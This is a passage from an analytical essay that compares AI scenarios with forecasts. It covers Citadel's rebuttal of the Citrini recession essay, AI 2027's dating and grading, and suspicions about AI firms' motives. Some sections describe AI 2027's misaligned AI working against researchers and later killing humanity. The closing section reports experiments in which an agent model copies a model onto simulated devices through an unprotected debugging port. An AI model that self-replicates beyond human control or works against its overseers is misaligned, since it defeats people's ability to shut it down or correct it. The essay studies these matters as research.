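The best-known reply came within days from Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm. The firm mocked the idea that anyone could infer the destruction of jobs "with significant certainty from a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack", though the essay had claimed no such certainty. It also reported that unemployment stood at 4.28%, that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. These figures count against a forecast of imminent collapse, but they are much weaker evidence against a story in which the recession begins in 2027.

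News reports then treated the essay's future events as claims about the present. Lichtenberg wrote that the essay "insists that software and consulting jobs are currently collapsing" and contrasted this with the rise in job advertisements. The essay sets its collapse in advertised jobs in late 2026, at least nine months after publication. IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* made the same comparison and called the scenario a prediction in its headline.

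Citadel's economic objections are better because they concern whether the story could happen at all. Citadel argued that companies adopt technology slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. It also argued that rapid automation would raise the price of computing power until human workers became cheaper for some tasks. That would be a natural brake, which the essay says does not exist.

It also objected that the money companies save doesn't vanish. In the essay's example, employees lose $30 million a year, of which AI suppliers gain $15 million and the company keeps $15 million. If the employees would have spent 90% of that money and its new owners spend 40%, consumer spending falls from $27 million to $12 million. Total demand then falls by $15 million unless investment, government spending or exports fill the gap. Citadel thinks they would, since owners invest their profits and democratic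 governments would respond to mass unemployment. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, adds that companies paying less for software can afford to hire and expand.

Citadel also said that a collapse in demand while measured output rises "violates accounting identities", because everything an economy produces shows up as somebody's spending, investment or exports. A scenario with that combination would be impossible, not just unlikely, but the essay mostly doesn't describe one. In the essay, investment in data centres holds output up at first, and total output then shrinks in 2027. The objection does apply to one late passage, which says that "the output is still there" in the middle of a slump.

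Citadel says the crisis would need near-total replacement of human labour, but unemployment in the story only reaches 10.2%. Much of the damage comes from losses on private loans, insurers' investments and mortgages, and Citadel's reply doesn't discuss these losses. A milder version of the essay also has some historical support. Lichtenberg cites the "Engels' pause", a period of the Industrial Revolution in Britain when output per person rose while wages stagnated.

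Overall, Citadel's note makes a good case that the scenario is improbable. Citrini had itself called the scenario a tail risk, so the two sides may not have disagreed much about how likely it was.

### Answering it as a story

Other readers took the label literally. The economics writer Noah Smith called the essay a story. Book and Film Globe's *The Sci Fi Short Story That Rocked Wall Street* reviewed it as science fiction. The reviewer, a former teacher, recognised it as a common class exercise, the letter to yourself from the future.

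In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the Citrini essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a news broadcast. He wrote that thousands of Americans panicked despite occasional announcements that the programme was a drama. Media historians have since argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. The parallel may be closer than Krugman intended, because accounts of the Citrini sell-off also made the audience's reaction look larger than the evidence supports.

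A listener who tuned in late might have believed that Martians were landing that evening, but nobody who read the essay in February 2026 could think it was already June 2028. Readers could, however, mistake an invented future for an expected one. Calling the essay fiction also doesn't settle whether AI agents will avoid card fees, which a shareholder in American Express needs to know.

### What a small probability does to a price

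A third way to read the essay is to accept the label but still treat the scenario as a reason to sell. Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast that interviewed van Geelen, described the scenario as worth attention "even if it's not the most likely outcome".

Suppose a share will be worth $100 without a crisis and $40 with one. Leaving aside interest and dislike of risk, an investor who gives the crisis a 5% chance should pay

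0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $40 = $97

If the chance rises to 10%, the price should be $94. The share loses about 3% of its value, even though the investor still thinks there is a 90% chance that the crisis won't happen.

The same calculation works for the whole market. In the story, the S&P 500 ends up 28% below its level at publication. If investors expected the crisis to cause a fall of that size, raising their estimate of its probability from 5% to about 9% would lower the index by 1%, as much as it fell on 23 February. So even if the essay had caused the entire fall, this would not show that investors ignored the disclaimer, because they could have believed it and still sold.

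American Express's fall is harder to explain this way. For the $97 share to drop 7.2%, investors would have to raise their estimate of the chance of a crisis from 5% to about 17%, and the essay contained no private data to justify that. The essay also said the scenario was chosen because others had neglected it, so its publication is weak evidence that the scenario will happen. Investors may have had a narrower worry, that AI agents could take business away from card companies. This could happen without a depression, and it is more likely than the whole story. An investor who had never considered it could reasonably change their mind after reading a good argument, even one with no new facts.

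Some traders may have thought the essay was nonsense but sold on Monday morning because they expected other people to take it seriously. Prices alone don't show whether a trader sold for this reason or because they now thought the scenario was more likely.

### Ten to fifteen per cent

The essay gives no probability, but van Geelen may have supplied one later. According to an online summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), he "explicitly assigns this a 10-15% probability" and calls it a tail risk, not a forecast. The summary is not very reliable, since it misspells the firm's name and dates the essay five days late. The figure is plausible because it fits both the phrase "left tail risks" and the podcast's own description, but anyone quoting it as his should first check the recording.

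If he did say it, he made a forecast, since even a low probability counts as one. He can still fairly call the essay "not a prediction" in the everyday sense, because he thinks the crisis probably won't happen. The essay is still a scenario, and the probability is a separate claim about it.

The number's meaning is less clear. He presumably meant the chance of some broader event, such as a deep recession that AI causes through white-collar job losses, because the chance of the exact story, in which ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff in October and Zendesk defaults the following September, must be far below 1%. Nobody can score the forecast until he says how deep the recession would have to be and by when.

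The number would also explain why Citrini's investments did not match its scenario, which might otherwise look like bad faith. Fahrutdinov reported that Citrini's own portfolio was not prepared for the crisis, and in June 2026 Citrini Research's *Macro Memo* (2026) called the firm "medium-term bullish" on the American economy and shares. An investor who believes in a one-in-eight chance of disaster can still have reason to own shares. If they expect shares to gain 10% with a probability of 87.5%, and to lose 38% otherwise, their expected gain is 4% on average.

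Traders have bet on whether the "Citrini scenario" will happen through Kalshi, a company that runs betting markets on events. A contract pays out if at least three of five conditions are met before July 2028. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* reproduces the rules, so readers can compare them with the essay.

| Condition in the contract | What happens in the essay |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | Met, at 10.2% |
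| S&P 500 more than 30% below its close on the contract's issue date | Probably not met: about 4,960 is 27% below the close on 23 February |
| Home values down more than 10% in a year in any of six named cities | Met in San Francisco, at 11% |
| Labour's share of gross domestic income below 50% | Apparently met, at 46% of GDP, a similar measure |
| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | Unclear: the essay mentions a "deflationary spiral" but gives no inflation figure |

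The essay's scenario only just meets the contract's conditions for a payout. If unemployment had been 9.9%, as the story's analysts expected, the contract might well have paid nothing.

Events unrelated to AI could also trigger it, since none of the five conditions mentions AI. A repeat of the 2008–09 financial crisis, with a crash in shares, falling house prices and a few months of falling consumer prices, would be enough. Kalshi's article about the market nevertheless presents the price as the chance of "a real-life Citrini scenario". The article also says that protesters occupy technology campuses for months, whereas in the essay they block the entrances to two companies' offices for three weeks.

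The price began at around 10% and had passed 30% by the time of that article, with more than $14 million traded. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) reports a price of 29% in mid-June and an estimate of 18.9% from Octagon AI's own model. The price may be higher than the probability traders assign. Someone who would lose their job or savings in a crash might pay 30 cents for a contract with a 20% chance of paying a dollar, as insurance.

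The market's 30% is therefore consistent with van Geelen's reported 10–15%. A trader who agreed with him could give a crisis caused by AI a 12% chance, give all other ways of meeting three of the conditions a combined 18%, and pay 30 cents.

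## A scenario that was also a forecast: AI 2027

Citrini Research opened its essay by denying that it was a prediction. Ten months earlier, in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues had launched the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story about AI that they presented in nearly the opposite way. On its website, they called the story their "best guess" and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." *AI 2027* is therefore both a scenario and a forecast, and much of the argument since has been about how closely the story matched what they expected.

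The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content of AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging. In the story, AI systems become good enough at programming during 2026 to speed up AI research at a fictional American company, OpenBrain. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027. By the end of that year, AI has overtaken people at every mental task, and researchers have found signs that OpenBrain's system is working against them. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months building a safer system, and people stay in control.

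In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast episode with Alexander and Kokotajlo, one of them said the storytelling was the easy part. The hard part was that "we also want to be right", and he thought the median outcome for such a forecast was total humiliation.

### How sure the authors were

The authors did not claim the same confidence for the whole story.

| Part of the story | How the authors described it |
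|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to the end of 2026 | "Substantially more grounded" than the rest, because they mostly extended existing trends |
| April 2027 | The last period "anywhere close to a robust prediction" |
| The rise to superhuman AI during 2027 | Roughly their median guess, but it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster |
| October 2027 onwards | Like guessing the moves of a much better chess player |
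| The race ending | What seemed most plausible to them |
| The slowdown ending | The likeliest way for people to stay in control, starting from the same decision |

The remark about April 2027 comes from the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The team runs a tabletop exercise based on the story, starting in that month, when OpenBrain has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers. The authors thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before then. After that, governments consider extreme moves, and the exercise goes differently every time. Most of 2027 therefore comes after the period for which the authors thought their predictions were robust.

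Even the team thought many of the story's details were improbable. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said the team chose what it thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI turns out to be misaligned, and then had to fill in specifics. He recalled giving the particular goals of the story's AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and said many of the authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story.

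Choosing the likeliest event at every step would have made the forecast worse. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In a story built from each month's likeliest outcome, it never does. But the chance of going three years without such an event is

0.97³⁶ ≈ 33%

so the story would leave out something that probably happens. Lifland thought the team had included too few surprises, though any particular surprise would have given critics another unlikely detail to attack.

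### Mode and median

In the first footnote on the AI 2027 site, the authors wrote that their "median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts", and that the story showed "something like our mode". Kokotajlo quoted the footnote in the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a LessWrong post.

The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances:

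| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later years, a few per cent each at most | 43% | |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. The median is 2030, because the running total passes 50% during that year. This forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027, even though that is the most likely year.

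The median can change while the mode stays the same. If the forecaster cuts the chance for 2028 to 10% and the chance for 2029 to 8%, and moves the probability removed to years after 2030, the total probability by the end of 2030 falls to 48%. This moves the median to 2031 and leaves the mode at 2027.

Either year could fairly be called a "best guess". Someone who wins a prize only for naming the exact year should say 2027, while someone who loses a pound for every year they are off should say 2030. People who hear that a story is a group's best guess are unlikely to ask which kind the group meant, and the second kind is closer to what most of them need for planning.

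Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was clearer than the footnote. He subtitled it "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one-in-five chance of things going at least as fast. This is compatible with calling 2027 the mode, since the table above has 2027 as the most likely year for AGI but gives only a 20% chance of AGI arriving by the end of that year.

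Another early response, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, had a section headed "Mode ≠ Median". As far as its author knew, nobody involved expected events to go as fast as they do in the story. The author said the modal and median dates differ because someone who keeps choosing the most plausible next step tends to leave out delays, as people do when they plan a building project.

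### Why the story stayed in 2027

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, and it was still 2027 a year later. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. By then, he wrote in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, "it was too late to rewrite the whole thing to happen a year later". In a longer account, he said the team had considered a rewrite, but it would have taken a lot of time and wouldn't really have changed the implications. He said they would have rewritten it if their modelling had made 2027 implausible. At launch, Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and that "it would be annoying to change".

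In another online discussion, someone suggested that the team had also picked 2027 for its "memetic value", or how well the idea would spread. Lifland answered that this wasn't an explicit consideration. He said he had given some weight to telling people that things could get strange very soon, but wasn't sure it had affected the decision. The story was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than an average of the team's views. In hindsight, Lifland thought it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his own median and Kokotajlo's.

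Lifland was defending his own project, and his bracketed wording leaves open the possibility that someone had a preference but didn't voice it. But the dated record supports his account, because Kokotajlo had been giving 2027 as his median since the end of 2022, long before there was a scenario to promote.

The work involved in a rewrite is a good explanation for the dates in the story, but not for leaving the caveat in a footnote. On 22 November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been the modal year and that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer". The team could have written this short paragraph in April.

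Some readers also believed that the date came from a model. The site included a timelines forecast with equations and simulations, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion said that most of the non-researchers they had spoken to were extremely surprised to learn that the model had not generated the story. Kokotajlo thought this understated the link between the research and the story. The team had worked on both in parallel for months and had imported its estimates of computing power directly into the story. The date, however, began as his own median, based on informal arguments and a crude early version of the later model. A member of the team estimated that the timelines model received about 5% as much effort as the story.

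This affects how much a flaw in the model should count against the date. Outside critics found several flaws, and Lifland accepted some of them. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. Kokotajlo had based his view that 2027 was the most likely year only partly on the calculation, so the flaws weakened that view but didn't refute it. For the same reason, readers who trusted the date because it seemed to come from a simulation trusted it too much.

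### The dates since publication

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists both men's median AGI forecasts over the years. They define AGI as a system better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is a more demanding definition than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

| Date of the estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
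|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The most likely year moved less. Lifland told AXRP that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both him and Kokotajlo, and that he thought Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 20%.

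In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone comes before AGI as the project defines it.

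Lifland's interview appeared in August 2026, but the medians he gave match those from January, and he warned that his actual timelines might already be somewhat shorter. Someone who sorts these statements by publication date would wrongly conclude that the forecasts lengthened again after April.

Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Lifland's medians for an automated coder and for AGI were about three years apart, yet his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. Suppose, for example, that each of two stages has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median total is six years. A reader who subtracts the first stage's median from the total would think the second stage was likely to take five years.

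### The dispute over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. The team's timelines had been "longer than 2027 when we published", he wrote, and had since lengthened a little more. He now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied, "bro what". Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included the exchange. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who is sceptical of the industry's claims, objected that the title outweighed anything in an appendix.

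Their objection depends on how people read. Almost a million people had visited the site, a video about it had drawn millions of views, and many others knew the story only from posts. Authors know that far more people see a title than a footnote, so if they put a year in the title, they are responsible for the message most people will take from it. Transformer summarized that message as AGI by 2027 if trends continue.

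This argument is sound as a claim about responsibility. Lifland partly accepted it when he told AXRP that the name had contributed to a stronger focus on dates than the team had anticipated. Kokotajlo wrote that he hadn't expected people "to make such a big deal of this". Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the reaction had been very predictable, which seems right, since the story has a year in its title.

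The objection doesn't show that the authors predicted AGI for 2027 and later retreated. Kokotajlo did not invent the distinction between mode and median in November to excuse a failure, since Alexander's subtitle and the response published by MIRI both date from the launch. Krishnan's claim that "timelines keep expanding" was true of the project's forecasts in 2025, but not over a longer period. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, and the project shortened its forecasts again in April 2026.

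Marcus also called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction", as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. This is difficult to combine with his other complaint, because a work of fiction can't get a date wrong. He may have meant that as a forecast it was worth no more than fiction, but then he was objecting to the reasoning, and a better title wouldn't have satisfied him.

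Kokotajlo replied that 2027 had been his median when the work began and that the others had later dates. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and both had since moved later as new evidence came in and the team improved its model. His defence, combining this reply with what he had written on LessWrong, is that the team disclosed the difference, that the most likely year is a legitimate choice for a story, and that moving the events by a year would have changed nothing important.

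The footnote disclosed the gap but gave no years, and its phrase "somewhat longer" covered a difference of one year for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. It referred readers to the timelines forecast for more. Kokotajlo, the lead author, recalled that the forecast gave the medians of Lifland and a co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, but not his own.

Setting the story in the most likely year is easier to defend. Lifland said he had no objection as long as the year falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about the choice. A story has to be set in some year, and using the median would have hidden the team's belief that AGI could well come sooner.

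Whether the date matters depends on the decision. For someone asking if AGI deserves attention this decade, 2027 and 2030 lead to the same answer. But a safety project that will finish at the end of 2028 has a 65% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, on the figures in the mode-and-median example. A funder who thought the forecaster expected AGI in 2027 might turn it down as too late.

### "End humanity in 2027"

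The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the apocalypse. In a clarification in January, the project listed the newspapers' mistakes. Some articles implied that he had been confident about 2027. Others attributed the default date on the model's website to him, although it was based on Lifland's settings, as stated in a note beside it. Some also compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with a different kind of figure from the new forecast.

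In the mode-and-median example, a journalist who reports the forecaster's mode one year and the median the next will announce a delay from 2027 to 2030, though the forecaster's numbers have not changed. The error grows if the journalist also confuses Kokotajlo with Lifland. The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half, but the gap between Kokotajlo's original mode and Lifland's latest median is seven and a half years.

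Lifland's own forecast also differed somewhat from the default date. A model's output is a projection, the date that follows if the model and its settings are right. Lifland thought this model left out some ways in which AI would speed up its own development, so his median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the output, but his forecast for the automated coder was a year and a half later.

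Inc ran a headline saying that an expert had predicted AI would "End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and in one of the two endings it wipes out humanity in 2030. Inc had presented the most likely year for superhuman AI as a firm date for extinction. Many of the authors gave extinction no more than even odds, even if a misaligned AI took control.

The newspapers were right that the forecast timelines had lengthened. The project admitted that comparing the old and new forecasts was "tricky" because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the model's website.

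The press is mostly to blame for the exaggerated delay and the date of extinction, since the correct information was in the story or next to the graph. AI 2027 is more to blame for the widespread belief that 2027 was its central estimate, because it put the year in its title, called its story a best guess and left the years out of the footnote. Readers who opened the site and ignored the footnote share a little of the responsibility, but someone who had only heard the title could hardly have known. People who came away thinking that AI 2027 treated AGI in 2027 as a serious possibility had understood it correctly.

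### Sixty-five per cent

The authors invited people to judge the story later, writing on the AI 2027 site that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". They graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. A later assessment put the figure nearer 75%.

In an exchange published by the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic objected that the 65% average mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the world. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, but "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17%. The project's side replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. It also called the uplift grade harsh, because AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in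 early 2025, so its starting level of uplift was too high.

That explains the low grade, but the grade still matters. In AI 2027, progress accelerates suddenly in 2027 because AI doubles and then triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. If this uplift is far behind schedule, the acceleration should come later, even if the data centres are on time. High revenue is weaker evidence for the acceleration, because customers may pay for AI that does little for AI research.

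A grade below 100% is also what the authors should have expected, because they thought events would probably go more slowly than in the story. AI passes the human level there in mid-2027, 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was about 39 months after publication. If that median had been exactly right, events would have moved at an average of

27 / 39 ≈ 69%

of the story's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 36%. A grade of 65% to 75% is therefore a miss for the dates in the story, roughly what Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected. The comparison is rough, since it assumes a constant ratio, and a small shortfall early on could grow if AI is slow to start speeding up its own development.

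Comparing events with the main line of AI 2027 grades the story, but grading the forecast requires the probabilities its authors gave. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then, that forecast gets a squared penalty of 0.04, while a person who had treated the title as a certainty would get a penalty of 1. Critics who count 2027 as a failed prediction are scoring Kokotajlo as if he had been certain. If AGI does arrive by then, his penalty is 0.64, and he couldn't fairly claim to have predicted it with confidence just because his story had the right year.

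When a scenario has no probabilities, its grader has too much freedom. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, and its success is one of the credentials on the *AI 2027* site. Astral Codex Ten wrote "He got it all right" but listed exceptions: American limits on chip exports to China came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda didn't appear. The scenario was still impressive for its date. But nobody had said in advance which details would count, so a hostile reader could have started with the propaganda and reached a lower grade.

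*AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains many numbers. By the end of 2026, the story has $1 trillion of worldwide investment in AI, annual revenue of $35 billion at OpenBrain, a 30% rise in the stock market over the year and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington. Readers can fairly mark each of these right or wrong, or measure how far out it was. But one miss doesn't show whether the authors were overconfident, because they may have thought, for example, that a protest of that size was only slightly more likely than a smaller one.

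Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 would also be little evidence that the later ones are right. AI 2027 mostly extended existing trends for those years, and a forecaster who expected the trends to level off in 2028 could have made the same predictions. The scenario became famous for its claims about what happens after AI starts to do most of the research.

The endings of AI 2027 may never be tested fairly. The race ending describes what follows if the committee votes to carry on, so it is conditional in the same way as the 510,000 deaths in the Imperial study. The scenario could even help prevent that condition from being met. JD Vance, the American vice-president, appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025, according to the Irish Examiner. If officials who had read about the race decided to slow down, the catastrophe would not happen, but that would not be evidence that the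 scenario was wrong about where the race led.

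## Who gains from the misreading and who loses

*AI 2027* probably gained readers from the year in its title, but its authors then had to keep explaining what they had meant by the year. Other people who write, report or criticise scenarios also have to choose between attention and accuracy. The table lists what each group could gain from each choice. The entries are inferences from each group's position and don't show what anyone intended.

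| Group | Possible gain if a scenario passes for a forecast | Possible gain from correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Their products seem powerful, and officials ask for their advice | Less pressure for strict laws, and fewer lawsuits from investors |
| Scenario authors | A larger audience and more influence | A record that others can score fairly |
| Campaigners | A sense of urgency | Supporters who stay after the supposed date has passed |
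| Sceptics | A bold claim that is easy to attack | Criticism that the author can't dismiss as a misreading |
| News outlets | More readers | More trust |
| Investors | A chance to buy from people who sell in fear | Prices closer to what companies are likely to earn |

People who act on the misreading are the most likely to lose. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference, contrasts people who think AI will soon do everything they do with people who think it will amplify their abilities. The first group may rush to make money before their skills lose their value, while the second has reason to spend the same years building skills. If a student gives up training after mistaking a scenario for a forecast, the loss falls on the student rather than the scenario's author.

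### Evidence about motives

There is little direct evidence of motive, and some of it counts against the suspicion that Citrini published a frightening essay to profit from bets against companies such as DoorDash. Fahrutdinov reported that Citrini had made no bets against DoorDash, American Express or ServiceNow, and that it owned shares in Nvidia and Alphabet, which an AI boom would help. Van Geelen does sell research, and said he would not have made the essay free if he had foreseen the reaction. The attention may have brought him paying subscribers, but that doesn't show he wrote the essay to get them.

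Authors can also have an honest reason to leave out caveats. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how AI could improve the world, Amodei (2024) explained that he gave many details because a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one. That is plausible, but the details also make a story seem more likely than it is.

The best evidence about campaigners comes from an older debate over cyber security. *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, a paper by Sean Lawson, describes advocates of stronger cyber defences who felt ignored. Some believed that exaggeration and fear persuade people better than rational discussion, so they told stories of attacks that bring down a whole economy. That AI campaigners think the same way is only a guess.

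News outlets have an obvious interest in publishing frightening stories. A Gizmodo writer mocking a viral story about a Europe defenceless against AI-powered hackers remarked that "ideas that scare people are sticky". This may explain why such stories spread, but it doesn't prove that any particular editor chose a headline because it was frightening.

Readers can also have a motive to treat a scenario as a forecast. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) applies the sociologist Jens Beckert's work on economic forecasts to energy scenarios. Beckert argued that relying on a forecast lets people appear rational and escape some of the blame if their decision turns out badly. An official who can say "the experts predicted it" has more of this protection than one who has to say "I picked one of several possible futures".

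### The charge against developers

The suspicion that AI companies profit from alarm is common. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, dismisses talk of slowing AI development as fantasy and says the companies don't intend any meaningful pause. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, offers a more developed argument. He was responding to the Axios report on AI companies' rehearsals for a catastrophe. With the implicit steps filled in, his argument runs roughly as follows:

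1. AI companies produce scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe, and the public hears about them.
2. Journalists treat the scenarios as evidence of danger, because serious people seem worried.
3. Members of Congress become frightened and act, with the companies' advice.
4. The resulting policies benefit the companies.
5. The companies foresee this benefit, and it is a main reason why they produce the scenarios.

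It would follow that the scenarios are largely marketing, and that readers should not treat them as evidence of danger.

Lawson relies mainly on history. In 1983, 100 million Americans watched "The Day After", a television film about nuclear war. RAND, which helped to invent modern wargaming, later gave the same name to a planning method. One of its exercises, published in 1996, imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson notes that cyberattacks have been Iran's least effective response in the present war. Government agencies, broadcasters and security firms have staged many similar exercises since the 1990s. He accepts that contingency planning is useful, but thinks the public debate has followed the same failed script for thirty years.

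The record of thirty years without a catastrophe counts against anyone who thought one was likely in any given year. At a 10% chance per year, the chance of getting through thirty years without one would be only 4% (0.9³⁰). But at 2% per year it would be about 55% (0.98³⁰), so the record is only weak evidence against planners who thought a catastrophe was unlikely but worth preparing for. The record also comes mostly from years when AI systems could do very little hacking.

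The second premise is well supported. Lawson's own summary is a small example of the problem, because he attaches the insiders' timetable of six to 12 months to the event in the companies' exercises, as some of the news reports do.

The fourth and fifth premises need more evidence. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson wrote that alarming stories seemed to have worked, since the United States had created a White House cybersecurity "czar" and a military Cyber Command. Real attacks could also explain those decisions. In 2026 he writes that such stories often backfire, which benefits nobody. A company might still use a tactic that often fails, but the failures make profit a less convincing explanation. The rehearsals were also private, and they couldn't frighten Congress if Congress didn't know about them. Axios reported that the companies were preparing to influence lawmakers after a disaster, but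 that kind of lobbying is different from spreading fear beforehand.

The danger could be real even if all five premises were true. A seller of burglar alarms profits from fear of burglary, but the seller's motives don't affect the burglary rate. The charge of self-interest gives readers a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't justify lowering their estimate of the danger below what it was before they heard the warning.

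### Three replies

Alarm can hurt the company that causes it. Frightened voters may demand strict laws, and the planners in the Axios report expected politicians to try to shut AI down. After an accident, victims could use a company's own warnings in court to show that it knew of the danger. Defenders of the charge can point out that large companies cope better than small ones with some rules, such as expensive testing requirements, but a shutdown would hurt the largest companies most.

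Sincere belief could also explain the warnings. In 2024, well before Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, Amodei told an interviewer that AI models might be able to "replicate and survive in the wild" sometime between 2025 and 2028, though he added that he could be wrong. But a sincere warning can also be good for business. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he talked more about risks than benefits partly because a company that praises AI can sound like a propagandist. Futurism ended its report on the interview, *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*, by saying that his insider's view made Anthropic's mission seem "all the more worthy".

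Companies sometimes correct exaggerated readings, as OpenAI did when it told Axios that it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable. This counts against the claim that the company only wants to spread fear, but it isn't strong evidence of good faith, because the correction was brief and OpenAI gave up little by making it.

Some observations would help to separate the explanations:

| What to look at | If profit is the main motive | If belief is the main motive |
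|---|---|---|
| Private estimates of the danger | Lower than the public warnings suggest | About the same |
| Warnings that could cost the company sales | Rare, or mostly about rivals' products | As common as warnings about rivals |
| Timing | Before votes and fundraising | After new test results |
| Corrections of press errors | Only when the error hurts the company | In both directions |
| Spending on safety | Small compared with the stated danger | Rises as the stated danger rises |

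Outsiders have some information on the last row. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. This figure is hard to judge because nobody has worked out how much a sincerely worried company would spend, and much safety work needs people more than computers, though critics may think 6% is very little for a danger to all humanity. Private estimates would be the most useful evidence, and they might come out in a lawsuit.

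Most companies probably have both motives. An executive can believe a warning and also notice that it attracts customers, and different people in the same company may have different motives.

### Smart ovens and television boxes

Three days after the Axios report, Anthropic published research that drew the same accusation. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an AI model could copy itself between cheap household devices without human help. Anyone trying to stop such a program would have no central computer to switch off.

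Their two main experiments tested different things. The table's details come from *Claude团队又搞事* ("The Claude team is making trouble again"), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, and from Townhall, a conservative American outlet. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and how many a model has is a rough measure of its size.

| | Running a model | Spreading a model |
|---|---|---|
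| Devices | 15 real Android TV boxes, at about $55 each | Eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud |
| Model on the devices | Gemma4-26B-A4B, with 26 billion parameters | A model with 8 billion parameters |
| Who put it there | The researchers, who split it between the boxes | GLM-5.2, a more capable model acting as an agent |
| Security to overcome | None | A debugging port that the researchers had left open without a password |
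| Result | 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second | All eight devices in four runs out of five, and seven in the other |

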